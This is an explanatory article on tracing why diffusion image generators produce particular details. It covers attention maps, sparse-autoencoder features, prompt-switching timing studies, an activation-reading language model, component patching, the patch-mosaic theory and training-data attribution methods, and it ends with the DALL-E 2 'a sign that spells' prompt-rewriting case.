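| Change | Keep the same | Question about the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| One word of the prompt | Noise, guidance, weights | Does it disappear when "sofa" becomes "rock"? |
| Starting noise | Prompt, guidance, weights | In how many of 100 pictures does it appear? |
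| Guidance | Prompt, noise, weights | Does it appear only when guidance is strong? |
| Weights | Prompt, noise, guidance | Does a retrained version of the model still add it? |

If the lamp appears in 80 of 100 pictures, the model's weights link such scenes with lamps, and the noise determines which 20 pictures lack one. If it appears in only two, the particular noise used for this picture explains much more of why the lamp is there. The causes also interact: a lamp may appear only when the prompt includes the word "sofa" and the noise has a bright patch, so it makes little sense to say that the prompt is 60% responsible for it.

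Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, searched Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the layers that determine details the prompt leaves open. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", used a separate classifier to label the gender, age or race shown, and trained simple classifiers to predict those labels from each layer's activations. Predictions were more accurate from self-attention layers, which exchange information between parts of the picture, than from cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt.

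A layer may predict the choice well only because it passes on what an earlier layer produced, so Zaleska and colleagues also pushed the activations of two to four self-attention layers toward the rarer option. Their measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.564 to 0.087, which corresponds to a change from about 90:10 to about 56:44 if the target is an even split. But an earlier method that changes features in the network's middle block reached 0.046, so the selected layers are an effective place to intervene but may not be where the choice is made.

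### Maps from words to regions

For details that the prompt does mention, the most common tool is the cross-attention map. In the older Stable Diffusion models, every position $i$ in the latent image compares itself with every word $j$ of the prompt and gives each word a weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $q_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers computed from the position, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are lists computed from the word. The output $o_i$ is what the position receives from the prompt. If we arrange the weights for "cat" in a grid and average them over layers and steps, we get a heat map of where the network attended to the word. The map often covers the cat in the finished image quite well.

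But the map shows only $a_{ij}$, while the picture depends on $a_{ij} v_j$. Suppose the weights at one position are 0.8 for "a" and 0.2 for "red," and that at full weight "a" would raise the redness there by 0.1 and "red" would raise it by 2. Then "a" contributes 0.08 and "red" contributes 0.4, five times as much, although the map for "red" is faint there. The weights at each position must also add up to one, so some words receive attention even where no word is relevant.

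*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a tool for viewing such maps over time, describes attention as an attribution signal and not as a complete account of the mechanism. It also warns that viewers may take the maps for proof of cause. (Its own user study was a pilot with eight responses.)

A map for a word can also mislead because some of the word's meaning has moved elsewhere. A text encoder mixes the words of a prompt before the generator receives them, so the entry for "sofa" may already contain some of "blue." In newer diffusion transformers, the mixing continues inside the generator. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the meaning of a prompt doesn't simply stay with the tokens that encode it. As the title indicates, some of it ends up in the fixed template text around the prompt, which a map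 for "sofa" would leave out. Information also flows from the picture to the text. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, October 2026 work by Dahary and colleagues found that the text entries in such a model hold substantial information about the coming picture even at early steps. If so, attention to the entry for "sofa" is partly attention to the picture itself.

A detail that the prompt never mentions, such as a lamp in an image prompted with "cat" and "sofa", has no word of its own to map. The map for one of those words may cover the lamp, but a better test of whether that word led to the lamp is to replace it, generate the image again from the same noise, and see whether the lamp is still there.

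### Adding and removing features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also find features for details that the prompt doesn't mention. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that makes an image in only one to four steps. They trained a separate SAE for each of four blocks through which the prompt enters the model, using activations from 1.5 million prompts.

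To test the features, they generated two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig instead of a bunny. They took the features most typical of the pig's region, added them while the model generated the bunny, and removed some of the bunny's features. The result was a mixture of the two animals. In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the intended content than single units did for the same amount of change. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved the object to another spot. The prompt still included the object, which may be why removing its features in one region was not enough.

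The blocks had different roles. Features from one late block were most useful for changing color, material, background and style, and features from the block before it were most useful for changing objects and details. A much earlier block seemed to control composition when Surkov and colleagues tried it by hand, but the test rarely selected its features. This is probably because the two pictures in each pair shared their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions hardly differed. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, had found a similar division in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Features in its middle layer grouped pet photographs by the animal's position, those in a later layer by breed, and those in an even later layer by textures such as grass.

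The features from SDXL Turbo also worked in the ordinary SDXL, which takes many steps, without further training. But guidance got in the way, and the formula above shows why. Suppose that adding a feature shifts a noise prediction by $\delta$:

| Where researchers add the feature | Shift in the guided prediction | With $w = 7.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| To both predictions | $\delta$ | $1\,\delta$ |
| To the one with the prompt | $w\delta$ | $7.5\,\delta$ |
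| To the one with the prompt, and subtract it from the other | $(2w-1)\,\delta$ | $14\,\delta$ |

Surkov and colleagues used the last option. Researchers who report that a feature has little effect on a guided model should state which of these options they tried.

Turning up a feature can change more than its name suggests. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that smiling also changes the cheeks, the eyes and the overall shape of the face, so a feature found without labels tends to mix several attributes. When they tested an existing method for adding a smile, it also changed hairstyle, gender and apparent identity at higher strength. The researchers instead used labeled concepts to select SAE features, and measured precision as the change in the intended attribute divided by the average change in the others. Their method scored 4.5 for smiling, the best of those tested,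 but only 1.06 for a big nose, which means the other attributes changed on average almost as much as the nose did, as measured by their classifiers.

Where an intervention works also differs from picture to picture. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to add glasses to characters in images made by SDXL Turbo. Changing the early blocks worked for the cartoon lion Simba, while changing the late blocks worked best for Jack Sparrow. These are only two examples, so it is unclear how common this is.

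### When layout, objects and style settle

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They named each feature after the objects in the regions where it was active, then used the features to predict where each object named in a prompt would appear in the finished picture.

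They scored the predictions by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and actual regions divided by the total area the two cover. The IoU was already about 0.26 during the first step, when a preview shows nothing recognizable. Two regions of 40 cells each that share 16 have an IoU of 16/64 = 0.25, so a score of 0.26 means the prediction roughly matches the layout. That score should be compared with the score of a guess that ignores the activations, such as a blob in the middle of the picture, where many objects are anyway. By the middle of the process, the accuracy had nearly stopped rising.

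Tinaz and colleagues also tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. Separately, they added features across the whole picture for a cartoon look, a beach and paintings.

| Part of the generation | Confining an object | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
| First 40% | Worked, and other content stayed | Changed the composition but not the style |
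| Next 40% | Failed, with distortions | Changed the style but not the composition |
| Last 20% | Changed only small details | Changed only fine texture |

In one of the failed attempts, the researchers tried to move a large book to the upper left of the image midway through generation. The book stayed where it was, and a teacup in the upper left turned into a second book. At that stage, the model could still change which object was in that place, but it could no longer change the layout.

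The early failures in the table are weak evidence that style emerges after layout. Tinaz and colleagues picked the style features by looking at pictures from the middle of the process. For the other stages, they took the features whose object names were closest in meaning to those of the features they had picked. A cartoon look has no typical objects, so the early "cartoon" feature may have been the wrong one.

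Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, studied timing without using any features. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched partway to one that asked for an old person. A vision-language model then checked whether the finished picture showed an old person. They repeated this with different noise, making the switch at every step, to find the share of pictures at each step in which the new prompt still took effect.

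The experiment covered about 800 concept descriptions on five models. Style, weather, season, time of day, color and unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to enter early. Age and gender could enter later. In models trained with a newer method called rectified flow, the new prompt had to arrive sooner than in the other diffusion models.

So a new prompt has to introduce a style early, while Tinaz and colleagues could still change it midway. These results are compatible because a new prompt acts through the network's normal processing, while a researcher who adds a feature directly can make it as strong as necessary. "Fixed" therefore always means fixed against a particular kind of change. The prompt switch is the relevant test of whether a different prompt would have changed the picture.

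Both methods need the researcher to interfere at many different steps. Yeung and colleagues looked for a way to read the timing from the features of a single run. An ordinary SAE has trouble with this because most of what is in the activations at one step carries over to the next. They took activations at six moments of a generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fitted a formula that predicts each moment $\mathbf{a}_i$ from the one before. Then they trained the SAE on the first activations and on what the formula failed to predict:

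$$\mathbf{r}_i = \mathbf{a}_i - (W_i\,\mathbf{a}_{i-1} + \mathbf{b}_i)$$

For example, suppose stripes enter at the third moment with strength 1, and 90% of their strength carries over from each moment to the next. The activations are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so the stripes seem to belong to four moments. Subtracting the part predicted from the previous moment leaves 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which shows when the stripes entered.

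To test the method, they switched prompts at one of four known moments, for instance from a cat to a tiger, and tried to identify when the switch happened from the five features that had changed most. The new SAE was right in 60% of 1,160 cases. An SAE trained on the ordinary activations was right in 25%, the same as guessing, because it assigned nearly every switch to the first of the four moments.

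They also compared their SAE with one modeled on *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), which trains a single SAE for all steps and gives it the current step as an input. On a diffusion transformer, their SAE located a switch 62% of the time and the *TIDE*-style one 54%, compared with 33% for guessing.

This could help determine when a detail such as the lamp appears, but the method requires comparing two runs, one with the lamp and one without. Yeung and colleagues also do not settle what the features mean or what causal role they play, and they studied one layer in each model.

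### Asking a language model about the activations

Someone still has to name SAE features, and a dictionary may lack the feature an investigator wants. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model, the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), to answer questions about the activations, using ordinary sentences. A small network compresses the activations of 1,024 image patches in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into 64 entries. The language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, receives these entries in place of words, followed by the question.

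The training data contained about 2.5 million questions with answers, based on 500,000 generated pictures. Some questions were about things in the prompt, and others were about details the prompt had left open, such as the dark green color of the letter. Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate versions for steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step generation. The table gives the accuracy at step 6 on new pictures, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge.

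| Source of the answer | Questions about the prompt | Questions the prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DAO without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| DAO with activations from mismatched pictures | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model looking at a preview | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| DAO | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The results for steps 13 and 21 appear only in a graph. DAO stayed ahead of all three alternatives. Its accuracy hardly changed on questions about the prompt and tended to rise on the open questions.

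A language model that only read the prompt got 80% to 90% of the questions about it right, so DAO's score on those questions is less impressive than it looks. The open questions are a better test, and on them DAO did better than models that had the prompt, including one that also had the preview. DAO scored 29 percentage points higher with activations from the right picture than with mismatched ones, though a third of its answers were wrong. Two AI judges agreed on more than 90% of DAO's answers, but no person checked the judging.

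### Why a correct prediction is not an explanation

If DAO correctly answers "dark green" at step 6, that shows the activations contained information about the color by then, but not where the color came from or whether the model used that information. For example, two numbers in the activations might both indicate green, with later layers using only one of them. DAO could answer correctly from the unused number, even though changing that number would leave the letter green.

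The answer also doesn't show that the model settled the color at step 6. When the program adds no fresh noise, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole picture, so a perfect reader could name the color before the first step. When a detail becomes readable therefore depends on the reader as well as the generator. This may explain why DAO reads colors relatively late, while Sammani and colleagues found that a new prompt has to introduce them early. The two studies also covered different colors, since many of DAO's questions are about small details that the prompt didn't mention, such as a hat.

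Yamamoto and colleagues therefore tested whether they could use DAO to change pictures. They retrained a small add-on to the generator until DAO, reading the activations at step 6, gave a desired answer such as "Pencil." If DAO had relied on incidental patterns, the retraining should have changed DAO's answers without turning the pictures into pencil sketches.

The experiment covered eight attributes, with 32 prompts each, and compared the results with those of Concept Sliders, an existing method that learns a change from a pair of opposite descriptions. It limited the average visual difference, measured with DreamSim, so that a method could not score well by replacing the whole picture.

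| Limit on change | Preview read by a vision-language model | Concept Sliders | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.758 | 0.812 |

The numbers are the share of pictures that showed the attribute. DAO's large lead at the tightest limit may partly reflect which strengths were tested. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for DAO but only four for Concept Sliders, each twice the one before. If one strength did too little and the next went over the limit, they had not tested any strength in between. The watercolor results fit this explanation, since the success of Concept Sliders jumped from 19% to 100% when the limit rose from 0.3 to 0.4. They also chose the best strengths on the same prompts used for the final scores, which probably inflates every method's score a little.

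The steering result makes it much less likely that DAO reads only incidental patterns, because it shows that the generator can produce a pencil sketch through activations that DAO recognizes. An earlier sketch may still have come about in another way.

### Finding the components responsible

Researchers can get closer to the cause of a particular picture by swapping parts of the computation between two runs. For example, they generate a picture of a house with a red door and another with a blue door, starting from the same noise. Then they repeat the red-door run but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output from the blue-door run. If the door turns blue, that component matters for the color.

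Yamamoto and colleagues had 1,375 components to consider, too many to swap one by one for every pair. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each swap from gradients:

$$\text{score}_c = (\mathbf{w}_c^{\text{red}} - \mathbf{w}_c^{\text{blue}}) \cdot \bar{\mathbf{g}}_c$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_c$ is the component's output in each run, and $\bar{\mathbf{g}}_c$ measures how strongly a small change in that output moves DAO's answer from "blue" toward "red." This gradient is averaged over 32 points between the two runs, as in integrated gradients for pixels. If the output differs by 0.5 between the runs and the average gradient is 3, the estimated effect is 1.5.

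Such an estimate can be wrong, so they actually swapped the components with the highest scores. The table shows how often the picture took on the other value, averaged over five attributes with 16 pairs each.

| Components swapped | Random choice | Chosen with the preview | Chosen with DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

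Swapping 32 components, about 2% of the total, was usually enough. DAO's advantage was largest for artistic style and for whether something looked wet. For the color of a door, the preview gave equally good results with 16 or 32 components.

Some of the highest-scoring components, especially in the first block, mattered for every attribute, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a component is specific to color or style. Yamamoto and colleagues also tried steering only eight components at a time. Steering the eight that scored highest for the intended attribute changed 34% of the pictures as intended, compared with 17% for the top eight for a different attribute and 8% for eight random components. For turning a door blue, the difference was small (33% against 24.5%). The components are partly specialized, but no single part of the model controls door color.

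Investigators can use these swaps to answer a question about one picture, but the method is less suited to explaining the dark green letter. The pairs came from prompts that stated the attribute, such as "red door" and "blue door," and Zaleska and colleagues suspect that models determine details the prompt leaves out differently. The components that make a letter green when the prompt asks for it may not be the ones that made this letter green without an instruction. An investigator could instead compare two runs with the same prompt and different noise, but these would differ in much more than the color.

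### Services that write text before they draw

Researchers have tested all these methods on models whose weights are public:

| Method | Generators tested |
|---|---|
| Locating unstated choices | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, SANA |
| SAE features | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL Turbo, SDXL, FLUX Schnell, PixArt, DiT-XL/2 |
| Switching prompts partway | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5, SDXL, PixArt, FLUX.1-dev |
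| DAO and component swaps | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |

These methods also need access to the generator's activations, except for prompt switching, which needs control over the individual steps. A customer of a commercial service usually gets only the finished picture, so the company would have to run these tests. DAO also has to be retrained for each generator, which took more than eight days on one GPU for each of the three steps.

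Some commercial services rewrite the user's prompt, or have a language model reason in text, before they generate a picture. None of these studies examined such a service, so they don't show whether the text explains the picture. The generator does at least receive the rewritten prompt. If the user typed "a doctor" and the service passed on "a doctor in a white coat," the added words may be why the picture includes a coat, though the generator might have added one anyway.

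An outsider can test this if the service shows the rewritten prompt and accepts an edited version without rewriting it again. Suppose a white coat appears in 48 of 50 pictures made with the phrase and 41 of 50 made without it. The phrase then made only a modest difference, since most of the coats would have appeared anyway. Many services don't let users fix the starting noise, so the comparison needs many pictures and can't show whether the phrase caused the coat in any particular one.

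Text that a model writes while reasoning needs the same test. The text may include a sensible reason for putting a tree on the left even if the generator would have put it there anyway. To check, an investigator would have to change the sentence with that reason, leave the rest alone and see whether the tree moves. Even a plan that the generator follows closely can't explain the details it leaves out, which still depend on the noise and the weights.

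## Tracing a generated image back to the training data

The parts of a generated picture that the prompt and the noise leave open depend on the model's weights, which come from the training images. To find out why a picture of a sofa includes a lamp, an investigator may therefore have to ask which photographs the model learned from. In theory, a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly would return one of its training images every time, which seems absurd.

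### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

Predicting the noise in a noisy picture $z_t$ amounts to guessing the clean picture underneath. With $N$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the best possible guess is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{x}(z_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert z_t - \alpha_t x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z_t - \alpha_t x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2}}$$

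As before, $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of image and noise. Each weight is the probability that the noisy picture started out as that training image. Early on, many images have some weight, so the average is a blur. Each step then moves the picture toward the images with the most weight, which raises their weight further, until one image has all the weight.

Suppose the training set consists of an all-black and an all-white image of 100 pixels, with black stored as −1 and white as +1. The pixel values of random noise typically add up to about 10 above or below zero. If the total is +10 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.1, the formula gives the white image a weight of 88%. By the time $\alpha_t$ reaches 0.5, the same total would give it more than 99.999%. The result is an exact copy of the white training image.

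Trained diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, but they mostly generate new ones. A model that perfectly met its training objective would only reproduce training images, so trained models must fall short of that objective in some useful way.

### From copies to mosaics

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025; first released December 2024) traces the failure to two limits built into convolutional networks. The first is locality. The network computes each output pixel from a limited window of the input, so distant parts of the picture can't affect each other within a step. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. This happens because the network uses the same filters everywhere, and as a result it computes each pixel without information about its position in the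 picture.

They then worked out the best possible denoiser under each limit. The formula is almost the same, except that the weighted average now runs over small patches of training images, and each pixel has its own weights, calculated from the patch around it.

| Limits on the denoiser | What it can produce |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Equivariance | Training images, possibly shifted |
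| Locality | Mosaics in which every patch keeps its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position |

In the black-and-white example, suppose that the network handles each quarter of the picture separately and that the noise in the four quarters adds up to +8, −3, +7 and −2. The total is still +10, so a denoiser that sees everything makes a white square. The local one makes the first and third quarters white and the other two black. With two choices for each of four quarters, there are

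$$2^4 = 16$$

possible pictures, of which 14 are new. With 64 independent patches, there would be about 18 billion billion.

Real windows overlap, which rules out some combinations. In Kamb and Ganguli's version of the example, each pixel has a 3-by-3 window, and its color must match the majority in that window. A lone white pixel on black can't remain, since eight of the nine pixels in its window are black. Kamb and Ganguli proved a general version of this rule for this kind of denoiser. If the process settles, every pixel in the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it, so one can trace every pixel to its source.

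### How well the theory predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained small CNNs on four collections of small images and gave the networks and the theory the same starting noise. They measured agreement between the resulting pictures by $r^2$, the share of the variation among one picture's pixels that the other accounts for. The table gives the median over 100 pictures, mostly for a simple eight-layer ResNet. It shows how closely the network's pictures match those from the theory and those from the ideal denoiser, which only copies training images.

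| Training images | Patch-mosaic theory | Pure copying |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, network with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The paper also reports 0.90 for clothes and small photographs, and the match depends somewhat on how many steps the network takes. The result for small photographs is the most convincing of the four. Even copying scores fairly well on clothes, because one shirt on a black background resembles another.

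The theory also explains a familiar fault in networks trained on clothes, which sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms. Given the same starting noise, the theory predicted the same errors. Late in the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture becomes a leg or not regardless of how many legs there already are.

Kamb and Ganguli can't yet predict the window sizes, which is the weak point of their theory. They had to measure the sizes in each trained network, where the windows shrink from a large part of the picture at the start to 3 by 3 pixels at the end, so the theory relies on measurements from the network it explains. They also had to adjust the theory for position. CNNs usually pad the edges of a picture with zeros, which gives them information about position near the edges. One larger network trained on faces seemed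 to have this information for every pixel, which makes sense because the eyes and mouths in that collection are nearly always in the same places.

Attention breaks the assumption of locality because it lets each part of the picture depend on every other part. The figure of 0.77 comes from one publicly available network. Some of its pictures were incoherent and closely matched the predicted mosaic. Others showed coherent objects and looked little like it. In the largest group, the network seemed to have formed an object from part of the mosaic and smoothed the background around it. Current text-to-image systems use attention throughout and work on compressed images, so these results don't show that their pictures are also mosaics.

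Calculating the theory's predictions requires a comparison with every patch in the training set. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) built on the theory by looking for a simpler description with only a few adjustable numbers. They used a method from physics that describes large-scale behavior without tracking every small detail. It predicts that in the early steps, connections between distant pixels spread roughly as heat does, so reaching twice the distance takes four times the progress (measured by the share of image in the mixture). Their measurements in networks trained on an artificial grid and on handwritten digits fit this prediction. These images are very simple, and the work leaves the question about attention open.

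### What the model would have made without an image

For larger models, researchers have no formula for tracing each pixel to its source, so they estimate what the model would have made from the same prompt and noise if certain images had been missing from its training. This is called training data attribution.

The reference test for whether certain training images influenced a generated picture is to remove them, retrain the model from scratch and generate the picture again from the same noise. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that models retrained after random removals turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures. If a picture changes a lot after particular images are removed, those images probably mattered.

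Researchers can measure the effect by comparing the old picture with the new one, or by testing how much worse the retrained model is at denoising the old picture. The two methods can give different results because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model's error on a picture can change without a matching change in what it generates. Comparing the pictures is closer to what people usually want to know.

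Retraining takes too much computing time for most purposes. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) retrained a diffusion model ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, which took about 207 hours in total. At roughly 20 hours per model, leaving out each of the 50,000 training images separately would take about a million hours, or more than a century, on the same hardware.

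Even that effort would miss some effects. Suppose the model learned about an unusual lamp from two nearly identical photographs. Removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, so both get a score of zero, but removing both makes the lamp disappear. We therefore can't find the influence of an artist or a category just by adding up scores for single images, and Murata and colleagues treat whole groups as the unit from the start.

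### Estimating the effect without retraining

Three recent methods avoid retraining in different ways. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) turns the patch-mosaic theory into a method that doesn't use the model at all. The method adds noise to the finished picture at five levels and compares each of its patches with every patch in the training set, using the same weights as the theory. A training image's score is the sum over its 100 best-matching patches at each position. The method can also mark those patches to show which part of a training photograph resembles which part of the picture.

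To check the scores, Zhao and colleagues drew 64 random halves of each training set and trained three models on each half. For every generated picture, they ranked the halves by the models' denoising error and compared this with the ranking the scores predicted. For pictures from a model trained on faces, the rank correlation was 0.14. D-TRAK, an established method that uses the model's gradients, reached 0.17. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.07 and 0.11. A perfect correlation would be 1, so both methods leave most of the differences between the halves unexplained.

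For each of 60 pictures, they also removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images and retrained the model. This changed the pixels slightly more than removing D-TRAK's choices did, but the change measured with CLIP was very slightly smaller. Each training set had only 5,000 images, so the test removed a fifth of them at once and is weak evidence about any single image.

Zhao and colleagues suggest the method for commercial models whose weights are secret. But it needs the training images, which companies often keep secret too. It also gives the same scores for every model trained on the same data, so it can't explain why two such models produce different pictures.

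GUDA, the method of Murata and colleagues, starts from the finished model and makes it forget one group. For each picture $x$, it then compares the two models:

$$\mathrm{GUDA}_k(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x;\ \text{full model}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x;\ \text{model without group } k)$$

The ELBO is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a picture. A high score means the picture has become less likely without the group. To make a model forget cats, the program trains the network to denoise noisy cat pictures toward similar pictures from the other categories. The target is again the ideal denoiser's weighted average, now with the cats left out. A second training goal keeps the network's behavior on the remaining pictures unchanged.

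For 2,048 pictures from the CIFAR-10 model, GUDA identified the same most influential category as full retraining did in 72.7% of cases. It took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining. DAS, another gradient method, reached 71.6% in 35 hours. The difference in accuracy between GUDA and DAS is small enough to be due to chance.

In a second test, Murata and colleagues further trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 artistic styles. The reference was a model further trained without one of the styles. For 16 of the styles, GUDA agreed with the reference 45.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The test covers only what the further training added, because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge collection of web images, some of which may show similar art.

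TID, from Liu and colleagues, estimates how much removing one training image would change the denoiser itself. The quantity it aims at is

$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\Big[\, w_\sigma \big\lVert F(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}) - F_{\setminus i}(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

where $\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}$ is the generated picture with noise $n$ added at level $\sigma$, $F$ is the trained network, $F_{\setminus i}$ is the same network trained without image $i$, and $w_\sigma$ is a weight for each noise level. Since nobody can afford to train $F_{\setminus i}$ for every image, TID approximates the difference with gradients:

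$$\tau_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\Big[ \big( g(\hat{x})^\top G^{-1} g(x_i) \big)^2 \Big]$$

Here $g$ lists how much the network's output for a noisy picture would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. If the outputs for two pictures depend on the same weights, learning from one picture affects the output for the other. The matrix $G$ reduces the importance of combinations of weights that matter for nearly every picture. The program adds the same noise to both pictures, and accuracy fell by 9% when it used different noise for each. Because of the square, the score doesn't distinguish a training image that made the generated picture more likely from one that made it less likely.

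TID still has to process every training image again for each new picture. TIDE, its student, is a small network that reads the diffusion model's activations and turns each picture into a short list of numbers. It learns to give two images similar lists when TID gives the pair a high score. Once the lists for the training images have been computed, TIDE can trace a new picture back to them in milliseconds, faster than the model generates it. Each combination of diffusion model and training set needs its own student.

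| Method | What it needs | Agreement with retraining | CLIP similarity on the same test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch comparison | Training images, no model | Rank correlation of 0.14 (faces) | 0.03 | Comparison with every training patch |
| GUDA | Model and groups of training images | Same top category in 73% of cases (CIFAR-10) | 66% | 2 hours for 2,048 pictures |
| TID | Model, gradients and training images | 0.89 (ArtBench-10 paintings) | 0.59 | New pass over the training set for each picture |
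| TIDE | Model, activations and a trained student | 0.85 (ArtBench-10 paintings) | 0.59 | Milliseconds per picture, after setup |

TID and TIDE were evaluated with the same test, so their scores can be compared directly. The patch comparison and GUDA were each tested differently, so their scores can be compared only with the CLIP score in the same row. For TID and TIDE, a score of 0.5 means removing the chosen images changed the pictures no more than removing random ones did, and 1 means the two kinds of change were completely distinct.

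### Similar images and influential images

A faster alternative to retraining is to search the training set for images that look like the generated one. CLIP does this in a fraction of a second, but its results match those of retraining poorly in most of these tests, even though they look persuasive next to the picture. Liu and colleagues' comparison shows this in more detail. They removed the top 2% of training images for each picture, retrained the model and measured the change in four ways. The table gives the average score. DINO is another image encoder, and MUCS is a slower method that makes the model forget the generated picture and records which training images it then denoises worse.

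| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO similarity | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Similarity methods did clearly worse on the first two collections. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, DINO matched DAS and did almost as well as MUCS. This is partly because one of the four measures of change used CLIP. Removing images with similar content is a good way to change the content that CLIP detects, and DINO beat every other method on MS-COCO by that measure only. TID did best by the other three.

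In this test, Liu and colleagues removed the top training images for all the generated pictures at once, so a picture may have changed because of images removed for a different picture. The scores are therefore good evidence of which method finds influential images in general, but weaker evidence of which images influenced any one picture.

Similarity fails to show which training images shaped a generated image for two reasons. First, training images can be redundant. If the training set has 500 photographs of nearly the same blue sofa, each closely resembles the generated sofa, but removing one would hardly change the result. Second, a training image can contribute a small part to a picture that it doesn't resemble overall. If the patch-mosaic theory is even roughly right, the lamp beside the sofa may come from photographs of hotel lobbies, which a search for similar pictures would rank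 low.

Similarity is the right tool for detecting copying. If a generated picture is almost identical to one unusual training photograph, the match is strong evidence of copying, whatever the model would have made without that photograph. Disputes over copyright and payment often confuse whether a training image was copied with whether the output depended on it. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation.

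Some methods are hard to judge because their tests reward picking similar images. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for attributing one aspect of a picture at a time, since a watercolor of a dog may owe its subject to one training image and its style to another. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, had it generate red triangles, and used their method to find which training images accounted for the color. The top choice was red 91% of the time, which shows that the method can separate color from shape. But a program that picked out red images would score 100%, so the experiment provides no evidence that the chosen images influenced the generated ones.

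### DALL-E 2 and the persistence of whiteness

Critics of visual culture also reason from generated pictures back to their sources, usually without access to the model or the data. Offert and Bell, who saw people in a feature visualization of a fence, could at least look through the photographs in ImageNet. Nobody outside OpenAI could look through the training images for DALL-E 2, the image generator the company released in 2022.

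*A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) starts from a study in which DALL-E 2, given prompts such as "CEO" and "Director," produced pictures of people who looked white and male 97% of the time. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make the pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population. It reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it didn't explain the technique. On the same day, the Twitter user Andy Baio tried the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman," "black" and "Asian." Apparently, the service was adding these words to some prompts, and the model had put them on the signs. Offert and Phan conclude that OpenAI had changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model.

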